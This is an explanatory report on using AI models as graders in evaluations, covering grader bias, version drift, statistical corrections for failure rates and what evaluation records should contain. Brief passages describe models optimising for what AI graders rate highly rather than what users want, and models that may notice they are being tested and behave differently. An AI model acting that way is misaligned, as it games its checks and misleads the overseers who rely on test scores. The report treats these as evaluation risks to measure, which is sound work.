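An AI grader is an ordinary language model prompted with scoring instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the tested system from a change in its grader, includes a typical prompt. It instructs the model to be a strict evaluator, lists the rubrics, sets a scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), and supplies the user's request and the reply. The grader must answer with one whole number per rubric and nothing else, so that software can read the result.

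Other graders give a pass or a fail, or pick the better of two replies. A comparison shows which of two versions is better but not how often either fails, so a developer with a 2% limit on failures needs pass-or-fail verdicts.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same grader may score the same reply differently on a second run. Running it several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this variation but does not correct a mistake the grader makes every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using several graders or several rubrics and measuring how well they agree. Suppose three graders each catch 80% of bad replies and wrongly flag 2% of good ones. If their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would catch about 90% of bad replies and wrongly flag about 0.1% of good ones. Three related models would probably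 share many of their errors, so voting would help much less.

Sometimes a grader returns no score. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter blocked the scoring of three of 1,498 items. So few missing scores hardly matter in a test of general helpfulness, but a safety test contains much more material that could trigger a filter. A developer that drops unscored replies from a safety test may be dropping its model's worst ones.

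### Agreement with people and the known biases

The usual case for AI graders goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. The choices of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, between pairs of answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. An AI grader could therefore replace a person in choosing between two everyday chat replies, at far lower cost.

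Zheng and colleagues also looked for biases. Graders often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. To test for length bias, the researchers padded some answers by repeating a list in different words. Two of the three graders preferred the padded version about nine times in ten, while GPT-4 did so about one time in ten. Two graders also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure.

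The order in which options are presented still affects much newer models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could pick the AI safety research proposal that experts preferred. Swapping the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the order effect, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate than the others after averaging. Sensitivity to order therefore seems to be a sign of weak judgement, which averaging can't correct.

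The chat developer's grader sees one reply at a time, so reply order isn't a problem, but reply length and model family might be. The developer can easily check both by using human labels to compare the grader's error rates on long and short replies, and on replies from the developer's own model and a competitor's. If the grader passes more bad replies from its own model family, its scores aren't a fair comparison of the two companies' models.

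### What a new version of the grader changes

Developers often replace a grader with its newer version without changing anything else. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals, which humans had already reviewed. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 proposals set aside for calibration, but on a wider pool the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

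Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each one, and when asked only to list faults, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Someone who spot-checked its comments would have seen nothing wrong. For a funder using the model to pick the top 30% of proposals, updating to this version would have replaced 59% of the selected proposals. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version could still tell good code from bad. An AI grader's good record on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

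Zhang and Yang recommend a remedy for each kind of change. If every score has moved by the same amount, the developer can convert old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, no conversion will work, so the developer has to score the old items again. If the grader has stopped distinguishing between items, the developer shouldn't use it. They propose an audit of about 200 calls to identify which change has happened. They chose the audit's cut-offs after seeing much of their data, but the audit also gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial models.

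Model updates can also greatly change how closely a grader agrees with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) followed five updates to models that scored exam essays. The researchers had predicted that an update would change a grader's severity but not its agreement with human markers. Severity changed in all five updates, and agreement clearly changed in four. Weighted kappa, the agreement measure exam boards use, rose by 0.12 to 0.17 with one update and fell by 0.09 to 0.13 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. The exam-scoring framework of 2012 allowed an engine's agreement with human markers to be at most 0.10 below the agreement between human markers, so one update could lower agreement by that whole margin. The hosting platform can change what it runs under a model's name, so it may have caused some of these shifts.

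A grader's scores also depend on its prompt. *Who Drifted* imitated a silent change of policy by keeping the same grader and adding an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. A developer that made such an edit without recording it could easily conclude that its chat model had got worse.

### Research proposals and answers that software can check

Baig and colleagues had to build their own standard of correctness, because nobody can look up which of two research proposals is better. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final test has 92 pairs with a clear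 gap in score, and other researchers would agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs, and the others did no better than chance. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, which is too wide to rank the models but still leaves Fable 5 below the human estimate. Fable 5 also depended on long reasoning, scoring only 48% at low effort.

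The scores were low partly because the models didn't follow the rubric's instruction not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had still relied on how well each one answered it 42% of the time. Deleting the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Developers therefore can't assume that a grader applies a rule just because it is in the prompt.

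The results are very different on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, as 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. The comparison is loose, because Baig and colleagues tested earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Still, a high score on problems with an answer key is weak evidence that a model can judge work that has no answer key.

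Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service test with some errors in its answer key. An agent that was confident and right looked overconfident if the key was wrong. When the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. Anyone who finds an error in a key can prove it and correct it for everyone, but when two experts disagree about a proposal, both may have good reasons.

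### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose the chat developer adopts a new grader, which flags 400 of the 10,000 replies (4%). To measure its accuracy, staff label another 2,000 replies, drawn at random from the same source, without seeing the grader's results. They find 50 bad replies, of which the grader flagged 40, and 1,950 good ones, of which it flagged 39. Its sensitivity, the share of bad replies it flags, is 40 / 50 = 0.80. Its specificity, the share of good replies it doesn't flag, is 1,911 / 1,950 = 0.98.

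Some flags are correct and some are false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

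= (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6%

About 256 of the 10,000 replies are bad. The grader catches 205 of them, misses 51, and wrongly flags 195 good ones, so nearly half its flags are false. Good replies outnumber bad ones by 38 to 1, so even a specificity of 0.98 produces many false flags.

The correction is very sensitive to this number. If the specificity were 0.97, the true rate would be 1.3%, and the version would pass the 2% limit instead of failing it. The staff estimated specificity from a sample, so the margin of error has to allow for that. Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

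variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the flag rate, n the number of test replies, θ the corrected rate, a the sensitivity, b the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of good and bad replies that people labelled. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 1,950 and m₁ = 50, the 95% range for θ is 1.6% to 3.6%. A manager who ignored the grader's errors would have reported 4%, with a range of 3.6% to 4.4%.

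Grading more replies would barely narrow the range, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the human sample. The range would still be 1.7% to 3.4% with ten million graded replies. With only 400 human labels, it would be roughly 0.5% to 5%, which is too wide for enforcing a 2% limit.

These ranges treat the 10,000 conversations as a sample of all the similar conversations users might have. NIST distinguishes estimating performance across all such conversations from measuring performance on a fixed set of items, which needs a different calculation. It recommends stating which of the two a score is for.

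### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two kinds of evidence is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The grader gives a cheap verdict on every reply, and the human labels measure how far its verdicts are off on average:

estimate = grader's rate on all replies + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labelled sample

In the labelled sample, people marked 50 replies as failures (2.5%) and the grader flagged 79 (3.95%). The estimate is 4.0 + (2.5 − 3.95) = 2.55%. The method doesn't require the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and it also works for scores on a scale.

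A refinement gives the grader less weight when it is less accurate:

estimate = human rate + w × (grader's rate on all replies − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight w is 1 in the basic method, and 0 would ignore the grader. The best value here is about 0.42. All the methods give similar estimates, but their ranges differ:

| Method | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 4.0% | 3.6% to 4.4% |
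| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 2.6% | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| The 2,000 human labels alone | 2.5% | 1.8% to 3.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | 2.55% | 1.8% to 3.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 0.42 | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.1% |

The human labels alone give a better estimate than the first correction and about as good an estimate as the basic form of prediction-powered inference. The grader made 49 mistakes on the 2,000 labelled replies, only 50 of which were bad, so its labels add nearly as much noise as information. With the right weight, they improve the estimate about as much as 1,000 extra human labels would.

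The first correction, the older of the two, is still useful because the developer may be able to reuse it. At three minutes a reply, labelling 2,000 replies takes 100 hours, which is too long to repeat for every weekly version. If next week's version is worse, with 5% bad replies, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the grader flags 5.9% and the older correction recovers the correct 5%. Prediction-powered inference with last week's labels gives 5.9 − 1.45 = 4.45%, because the grader's average error depends on the mix of good and bad replies. Lee and colleagues recommend the older correction for this reason.

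### When to measure the grader again

This assumes that the grader is as accurate on the new version as on the old one. Suppose the new version gives its bad advice in longer, more polished replies, so the grader's sensitivity falls to 0.60. If 2.5% of replies are bad, the grader flags 3.45%. The developer, still assuming a sensitivity of 0.80, calculates a failure rate of 1.9% and releases the version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of using one set of human labels for several tested models.

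The risk is greatest when developers train models against AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a grader's error rate on earlier replies is poor evidence of how accurately it will assess a model that has since learned to produce replies that graders rate highly.

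The developer therefore needs to check the grader after several kinds of change:

| What changed | Check before using the scores |
|---|---|
| Grader model or hosting service | Run the old and new graders on the same human-labelled replies, and compare their error rates, ranking and spread of scores |
| Prompt, rubric or scale | The same check, plus new human labels if the definition of a bad reply has changed |
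| Tested model | New human labels on a random sample of its replies |
| Users, topics or languages | New human labels from the new group |

Rechecking a grader after it changes takes little extra work because the developer can reuse its human-labelled replies. Running 200 of them through the grader before each weekly test would also reveal a large change that the supplier hadn't announced. Anyone who edits the grader's prompt to fit the labels needs a separate set of labelled replies for the final measurement, or the grader will look more accurate than it is.

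Checking a changed chat model takes more work, and the developer changes its model every week. A full sample of 2,000 might be reasonable when the developer trains a substantially new model, and a smaller sample for minor updates.

The sample also has to represent the replies the grader will score. If 1% of conversations are health questions from teenagers, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 20 of them. Even if 15% of the replies to these are bad, the sample will contain only about three bad replies, far too few to measure how many the grader misses. The developer should label extra conversations of this kind and give them less weight in the overall figure.

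### When people must read transcripts

The corrected range of 1.6% to 3.6% doesn't settle whether the version passes, but reading all 400 flagged replies would. This would take 20 hours and confirm about 205 bad replies. That is more than the limit of 200 in 10,000, so the version would fail regardless of how many bad replies the grader missed.

When a version seems to pass, the unflagged replies need checking, because they may include enough bad replies that the grader missed to push the version over the limit. Reading the 400 flagged replies and a random 600 of the unflagged ones would take 50 hours and estimate the failure rate about as precisely as labelling 2,000 random replies, which would take 100 hours.

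The developer should write the reading rule before the test, because afterwards staff will be tempted to read only when they dislike the result. A workable rule would require people to read:

- a random sample of unflagged replies every week, whatever the score
- every flagged reply, if the corrected range includes the limit
- every reply that the grader failed to score or that two graders scored differently
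- every reply that any grader marks as a possible danger to life

With this grader and 2,000 labels, a version would need an estimated failure rate of about 1% for its whole range to fall below the limit. A developer that finds this too strict can use more labels or a better grader.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using AI scanners to search transcripts for particular faults. It wants people to check a representative sample of the scanners' findings too, since a scanner is another AI grader.

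### Whether the exam-scoring thresholds carry over

The new grader's results are another reason not to apply exam boards' thresholds to rare failures. The new grader catches 80% of bad replies and the earlier one caught only half, but the new grader has a lower kappa (0.61, compared with 0.66) because of its false alarms. The standardised mean difference is about 0.09 for both, so that threshold can't distinguish them either.

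The developer would do better to set separate limits for sensitivity and specificity, based on the harm each kind of error could do. A missed reply about an overdose could lead to a death, while a false alarm takes three minutes of someone's time.

The threshold that compares an engine with a second human marker fails differently, because it can pass a random grader when human agreement is low. When the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed 53% of the time, their kappa was roughly 0.06. A grader that tossed a coin would score 0, within the permitted 0.10 of theirs. Even on the final pairs, where experts agree 77% of the time, human kappa is only about 0.54, so the experts would miss the 0.70 threshold.

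Graders can disagree even when they are careful. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, which more time might have prevented, since each proposal got about six minutes of individual scoring. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views on what makes research valuable. Averaging the scores would hide these differences. A developer whose labellers disagree about what counts as harmful advice should report the failure rate under both the strict and the lenient reading, and have a manager choose between them.

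Labellers may also know less than the model. If staff wrongly fail 1% of good medical replies because they don't recognise an unusual but correct treatment, the measured failure rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.5%, and a grader that passed those replies is wrongly marked as mistaken. More labels from the same people won't help. The developer can hire specialists, have them check each claim against a clinical reference, or insert known errors into correct replies and count how many the grader catches. The developer knows the right answer for inserted errors, but they may be easier to spot than real ones. Results on specially chosen items can be very misleading, as when Gemma's apparent strictness on the calibration proposals shrank to about a third of its size in the wider pool.

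## From 2024: what the record of an evaluation should contain

A release manager who hears only that the chat developer's new grader flagged 4% of replies can't tell that the true failure rate is nearer 2.5%. To work that out, the manager needs the grader's error rates, which are useful only if the manager also knows which grader, prompt and chat model the staff measured. Since 2024, government institutes and academic researchers have written several lists of what evaluators should record. The lists are largely consistent, but people disagree more about whom the record is for and how rigid its format should be.

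### The main guidance and its status

NIST published *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It was still a draft in early December. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has since issued drafts on related subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing a customised assessment, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers studies of how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

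The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, completed its own document in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the document as guidance for third-party evaluators that builds on NIST's draft. NIST had said in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that either list is right.

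The Network's document covers tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how likely it is to behave in a certain way. The chat developer's test measures how often a model gives harmful advice, so it is formally out of scope. Most of the advice on records still applies, because a change of grader can distort a harm score as easily as a maths score.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the chat developer, the grader's error rates would be evidence of internal validity, the origin of the conversations would be evidence of external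 validity, and the saved code and settings would support reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months before the final code, lists practices that may promote each quality, sorted by stage from design to documentation.

Signatories also have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like but are too few to confirm its score. If 2.5% of replies are harmful, five random replies will include a harmful one only about 12% of the time.

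### Before the run

The Network advises evaluators to decide first why they are running a test, and then exactly what it should measure. They should define this construct in testable terms, state what the definition excludes, and measure the construct's components separately. The chat developer might define harmful advice as advice that would probably damage the user's health, safety or finances if followed. Rude replies and needless refusals fall outside this definition, so the record should list both as exclusions.

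The date of the definition matters because people who have seen a disappointing score can usually find a respectable reason to calculate it differently. They might drop the replies that the grader couldn't score, choose the more lenient reading of the rubric, or leave out a topic where the labels seem doubtful. Suppose a version should fail, but staff have five defensible ways to score it, each with an independent 10% chance of bringing it under the limit. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. It would be lower in practice because real alternatives overlap. However, a reader who sees only the chosen method can't tell how many others the staff tried.

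Preregistration, which other research fields adopted to prevent this, means agreeing on the objectives and method before collecting data. For AI evaluations, the Network describes it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before evaluators start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report early makes staff decide which numbers they will publish before they know them. The Network calls preregistration best practice only in its glossary and doesn't list it among the steps an evaluator should follow.

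A company that releases every week can't hold a new review for each test, but it can approve one standing plan and require a dated reason for every amendment. The plan has to be kept in a system that logs edits, or by someone outside the team. Otherwise anyone can write or change the plan after a test and claim it was agreed in advance.

### During the run

Evaluators rarely get a test right on the first attempt. They may reword an ambiguous instruction, correct a grader that misapplies part of the rubric, or give the model longer to reason. The Network accepts such changes if evaluators record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and if they calculate the final score on items they didn't use for tuning. Evaluators should also list the settings they tried and dropped. A score from the best of 20 prompts deserves less trust than the same score from the first prompt, and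 readers need the list to know how the score was obtained.

For the run itself, the Network recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grader, along with:

- the model's version and the company that ran it, because companies may run the same model differently, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power
- the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the test software
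- settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempt to get round them
- a tag that marks each run as debugging, tuning or final.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI safety institute on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED, adds to the record the prompt and version of any AI grader and how much people checked its scores. These details would fill a gap in the AI Act's technical file, which can omit a grader's rubric and error rate.

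The test needs a version number too. Under the numbering scheme the Network suggests, a redesigned rubric might take the chat developer's test from version 2.3.1 to 3.0.0, while a bug fix would take it only to 2.3.2. A manager who sees 3.0.0 knows not to compare this week's score directly with last week's.

Even a perfect record won't let anyone reproduce the outputs exactly. A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the company running it groups requests. A supplier may also withdraw the grader. The National Fair Housing Alliance called this a significant practical risk when it used an AI grader to test whether models steer homebuyers by race, and it wants evaluators to plan for a replacement. The chat developer should therefore keep its 2,000 human-labelled replies for as long as it wants to compare old scores with new ones.

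### Reporting the result

If a model's reasoning or reply includes a remark that it may be in a test, its behaviour is doubtful evidence of how it treats real users. The Network advises evaluators to report such remarks beside the score and discuss how they affect the score's validity. Software can find the remarks and compare failure rates with and without them, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the conversations that prompt them may be unusual in other ways. Finding no such remarks is also weak reassurance, because a model may detect a test without any mention of it in its output, and researchers are still working out how to measure this.

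ISED illustrates the margin of error with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% range is 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. The warning is fair for 100 questions, but overlapping ranges are only a rough guide. With 1,000 questions, the ranges for 83% and 87% would still overlap slightly (80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%), but two equally good models would show a gap of four points or more only about once in 80 comparisons. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question is usually more precise, and this requires the results for each question.

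Repeated runs show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, which a margin of error can't. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One fails the same 30 every time, so its owner can give those to a person. The other fails a different 30 on each run, so its owner can't rely on it for any task. Princeton researchers who commented on the NIST draft tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 while reliability had barely improved. Their comment asks NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

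NIST's draft ends with qualified claims, which are conclusions that go no further than the evidence. The chat developer could not claim that "Version 37 is safe", because it tested only one kind of harm in single replies. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to state whether a system will assist a person or act alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for a system that acts alone. The Network's document leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who followed only that document could keep an excellent record and still draw an unjustified conclusion.

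### A complete record for the chat developer

With invented names and settings, the record for the version that the new grader scored might look like this:

| Entry | What the developer records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether version 37 may replace version 36 for all users | Before |
| Construct | Advice that would probably damage the user's health, safety or finances if followed. Excludes rudeness and needless refusals | Before |
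| Test items | Conversation set 12 (10,000 items), with a datasheet on its sources and gaps | Before |
| Decision rule | Release if no more than 200 of the 10,000 replies fail. If the estimated range includes 2%, staff read every flagged reply | Before |
| Analysis plan | Prediction-powered inference with 2,000 new human labels. Staff read any reply that the grader can't score | Before |
| Tested model | Version 37 on the company's own servers, safeguards on | At the run |
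| Settings | System prompt 14, temperature 1, at most 4,000 tokens per reply, no tools, one reply per conversation | At the run |
| Grader | Supplier's model name and dated version, grading prompt 9, rubric 4, temperature 0 | At the run |
| Code | Test version 3.0.0, with commit hash | At the run |
| Changes | New grader since last week. A pilot on 200 spare conversations showed the software cutting replies off at 1,000 tokens, so staff raised the limit. Flags in the pilot fell from 11 to 8 | As they happened |
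| Logs | 10,000 transcripts with the grader's input and verdict for each, tagged "final". Pilot logs tagged separately | At the run |
| Grader's accuracy | Caught 40 of 50 bad replies and wrongly flagged 39 of 1,950 good ones | After |
| Result | 400 flags. Estimated failure rate on similar conversations 2.5%, 95% range 2.0% to 3.1%. Table by age and topic attached | After |
| Missing scores | 7 replies. Staff read them all and found no failures | After |
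| Human reading | Staff read all 400 flagged replies and confirmed 205 failures | After |
| Signs of test awareness | 40 transcripts mention a possible test. The grader flagged one of them, too few to compare | After |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer tested its own model. The labellers are employees, but they don't report to the release manager and didn't see the grader's verdicts | After |
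| Qualified claim | At least 205 of version 37's 10,000 replies gave harmful advice. The test did not cover longer exchanges or needless refusals | After |
| Decision | Not released, with the manager's name and the date | After |

Staff have to write the purpose and the construct themselves, but both largely carry over from week to week.

Staff would probably be most tempted to leave out the entry on changes. Raising the token limit was reasonable, since a reply cut off halfway may lose its safety warning. But it also lowered the failure rate, and a reader who knows this can ask whether the version real users get has the same limit.

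### Four reporting forms

Researchers have turned such lists into standard forms for different subjects and readers. STREAM, published in 2025 by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, proposes documenting the context of an audit rather than the system being audited. Florian Bordes and colleagues designed Eval Factsheets (2025) to describe evaluations, much as a datasheet describes a dataset. *Evaluation Cards* combines information about models, benchmarks and individual runs on a public website.

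| Form | Subject | Main fields | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in a developer's model report | Relevance to the threat, test design and scoring, efforts to bring out the model's full ability, results, baselines for comparison, interpretation | Outside experts who judge whether the results support the developer's claims |
| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an audit | Auditor's identity, scope, method, access and resources, integrity of the process, review | Policymakers and others who rely on audits |
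| Eval Factsheets | A benchmark or other evaluation | Context, scope, structure, method, evidence of validity and reliability | Researchers and practitioners who choose or compare tests |
| Evaluation Cards | Published scores | Benchmark's goals and limits, run settings, who reported the score, differences between reports | Researchers in one view; regulators and other non-specialists in another |

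STREAM wouldn't suit the chat developer, whose test has nothing to do with weapons. An Eval Factsheet could describe the 10,000 conversations and the rubric, and would need few changes from week to week. An Audit Card would be the best place to disclose that the labellers are employees, and Evaluation Cards would hold the weekly score and settings. The developer might reasonably use parts of all three.

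Evaluation Cards draws its fields from 730 recommendations in 52 papers and then reports interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility, while everyone in a policy role asked who had reported a result. The website therefore presents the same gap in two ways, showing researchers which settings are missing and telling other readers in a plain sentence that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

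*Evaluation Cards* also includes a comparison with 15 earlier forms and tools, and it is the only one to get full marks in every category. The categories include features it was designed to have, namely separate views for different readers and a tool for monitoring public reporting. The comparison is good evidence that the other forms cover less, but a narrow form can still be better for its own purpose.

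### What an audit of public results found

Evaluation Cards also used its system to audit public reporting. As of 4 June 2026, its collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions. Its three headline figures each count something different.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked a basic reproducibility field. A combination counted as incomplete if it lacked the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. Tests of agents also needed a plan and a statement of limits, and none had either. Some models, including GPT-5 in its reasoning form, don't let outside testers set a temperature, so an empty field isn't always an omission. But a combination with every required field could still lack the prompt or the grader's version,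 so far fewer than 3.5% may be repeatable.

The audit could compare developers' reports with third parties' reports for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' contained only 16.6% of them on average. This suggests that developers, who know their settings best, were less likely than third parties to publish them.

Median documentation completeness was 10.7%, the equivalent of three of the 28 fields that the system tried to fill for each benchmark. Partial answers earned partial credit. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card, a description that software compiles from papers and public repositories. The median almost certainly falls among the other two-thirds, for which the system had little information. Among benchmarks with a reported GPT-5 score, completeness was 93% with a card and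 11% without. The median therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks had cards, and a benchmark with a low score may have a thorough paper that the system hadn't processed.

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a score reported by only one party. That party was often not the developer. Third parties supplied 87% of the results for GPT-5, for example. The 98.2% figure shows how rarely anyone can compare two reports, but not how often a single report is wrong.

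Where the system could compare the same measure across organisations, scores differed by more than its 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. A version field would record which one each used. Smaller gaps may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't take into account. If two laboratories each test the same model on their own set of 100 questions, and its true score is 80%, their results will differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

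The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for almost every benchmark, but the collection's sources may not have had a place for such a link.

These figures don't measure what companies keep privately. A developer may keep every log and setting but publish only the score. The audit is therefore good evidence that outsiders can rarely check evaluators' work, but it gives little evidence that the work is careless. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't use a private record unless the developer shares it.

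### What civil society groups wanted from NIST

The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups told NIST in March 2026 that a well-run evaluation can still miss the harms that matter most. In the Alliance's housing test, the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure, and the draft had no explicit guidance on civil rights for that stage. The groups wanted tests in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check whether a model treats people differently because of a protected characteristic and whether it has a disparate impact.

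This is a strong objection to relying on records alone. The chat developer could complete every entry in its record and never learn that its model gives worse financial advice to people with foreign names, because nothing in the construct would prompt anyone to check. A mandatory entry on which groups the test compared, and why, would at least expose the omission. But the organizations asked NIST to "require" several such checks, which voluntary guidance can't do. They also asked for disparate impact tests while the federal government was moving to abandon its own disparate impact rules.

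The groups also objected to the draft's intended reader. NIST wrote it for technical staff, and the groups wanted it to stress that legal and compliance teams should help set the objectives. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that people without technical training increasingly use evaluation results, for example in insurance and certification. NIST acknowledged such readers when it announced the draft, but a record written for engineers won't help an insurer who doesn't know what a model's temperature setting is. The qualified claim and the decision rule are the entries most worth writing in plain language.

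Finally, the groups wanted human review alongside automated tests. The Alliance's manual checks had found invented content and faulty prompts that its automated scoring missed. The groups also asked NIST to recommend what evaluators should do when a test reveals harm. One answer is the chat developer's decision rule, which commits the manager, before anyone knows the score, to holding back the version.

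### Whether rigid templates invite gaming

Canada's AI safety institute favours templates but warns, in the post published by ISED, that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The post gives no example of gaming, but Evaluation Cards could be gamed. EvalEval, the coalition behind it, encourages evaluators to document temperature and maximum length to improve the ratings on their results. A company could report those two settings for a chat test and clear the reproducibility warning, yet leave out the grader, the rubric and the prompts it discarded. EvalEval tries to limit this by giving no grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness, but the site does show a completeness score, which companies can quote in their marketing.

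A flexible form, such as NIST's templates for public documentation, has the opposite weakness, because evaluators who can choose what to report will tend to report what looks good.

It is probably better to fix some entries and leave others open. Versions, settings, counts and dates can be compulsory, because anyone with access to the logs can check them, so a team would have to lie to game them. The reasons for a construct or a change to the protocol need free text, because everyone would tick a box labelled "limitations considered". ISED also wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact, so a university team testing a spelling tool could omit most of the chat developer's 19 entries. Even for a small team, the fixed entries should include the number of runs and the number of protocols tried, because these take a few seconds to write down and a reader can't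 tell a typical result from the best of many without them.

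## Data governance for test items, user data and logs

The record of version 37 identifies a set of 10,000 conversations and includes a transcript for each. The developer has to keep these test items out of its models' training data, keep users' personal details from anyone who doesn't need them, and stop anyone from secretly altering the logs. These duties conflict when a test item is a real person's conversation, because an auditor may want to read it years later and the person may want it deleted.

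### Provenance, licences and wrong answers

The developer should record where each test item came from, the terms under which it was obtained, and who decided what counts as a correct answer. A licence for academic research may not allow a company to use the items to test a product. A share-alike licence allows anyone who receives an adapted dataset to pass it on, so the items are hard to keep private once an outside tester has a copy.

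Faulty items are common even in carefully checked tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair problems, each reviewed by three engineers before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI later rechecked 138 problems that one of its models couldn't solve consistently, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. Often the tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose these problems for their difficulty, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it.

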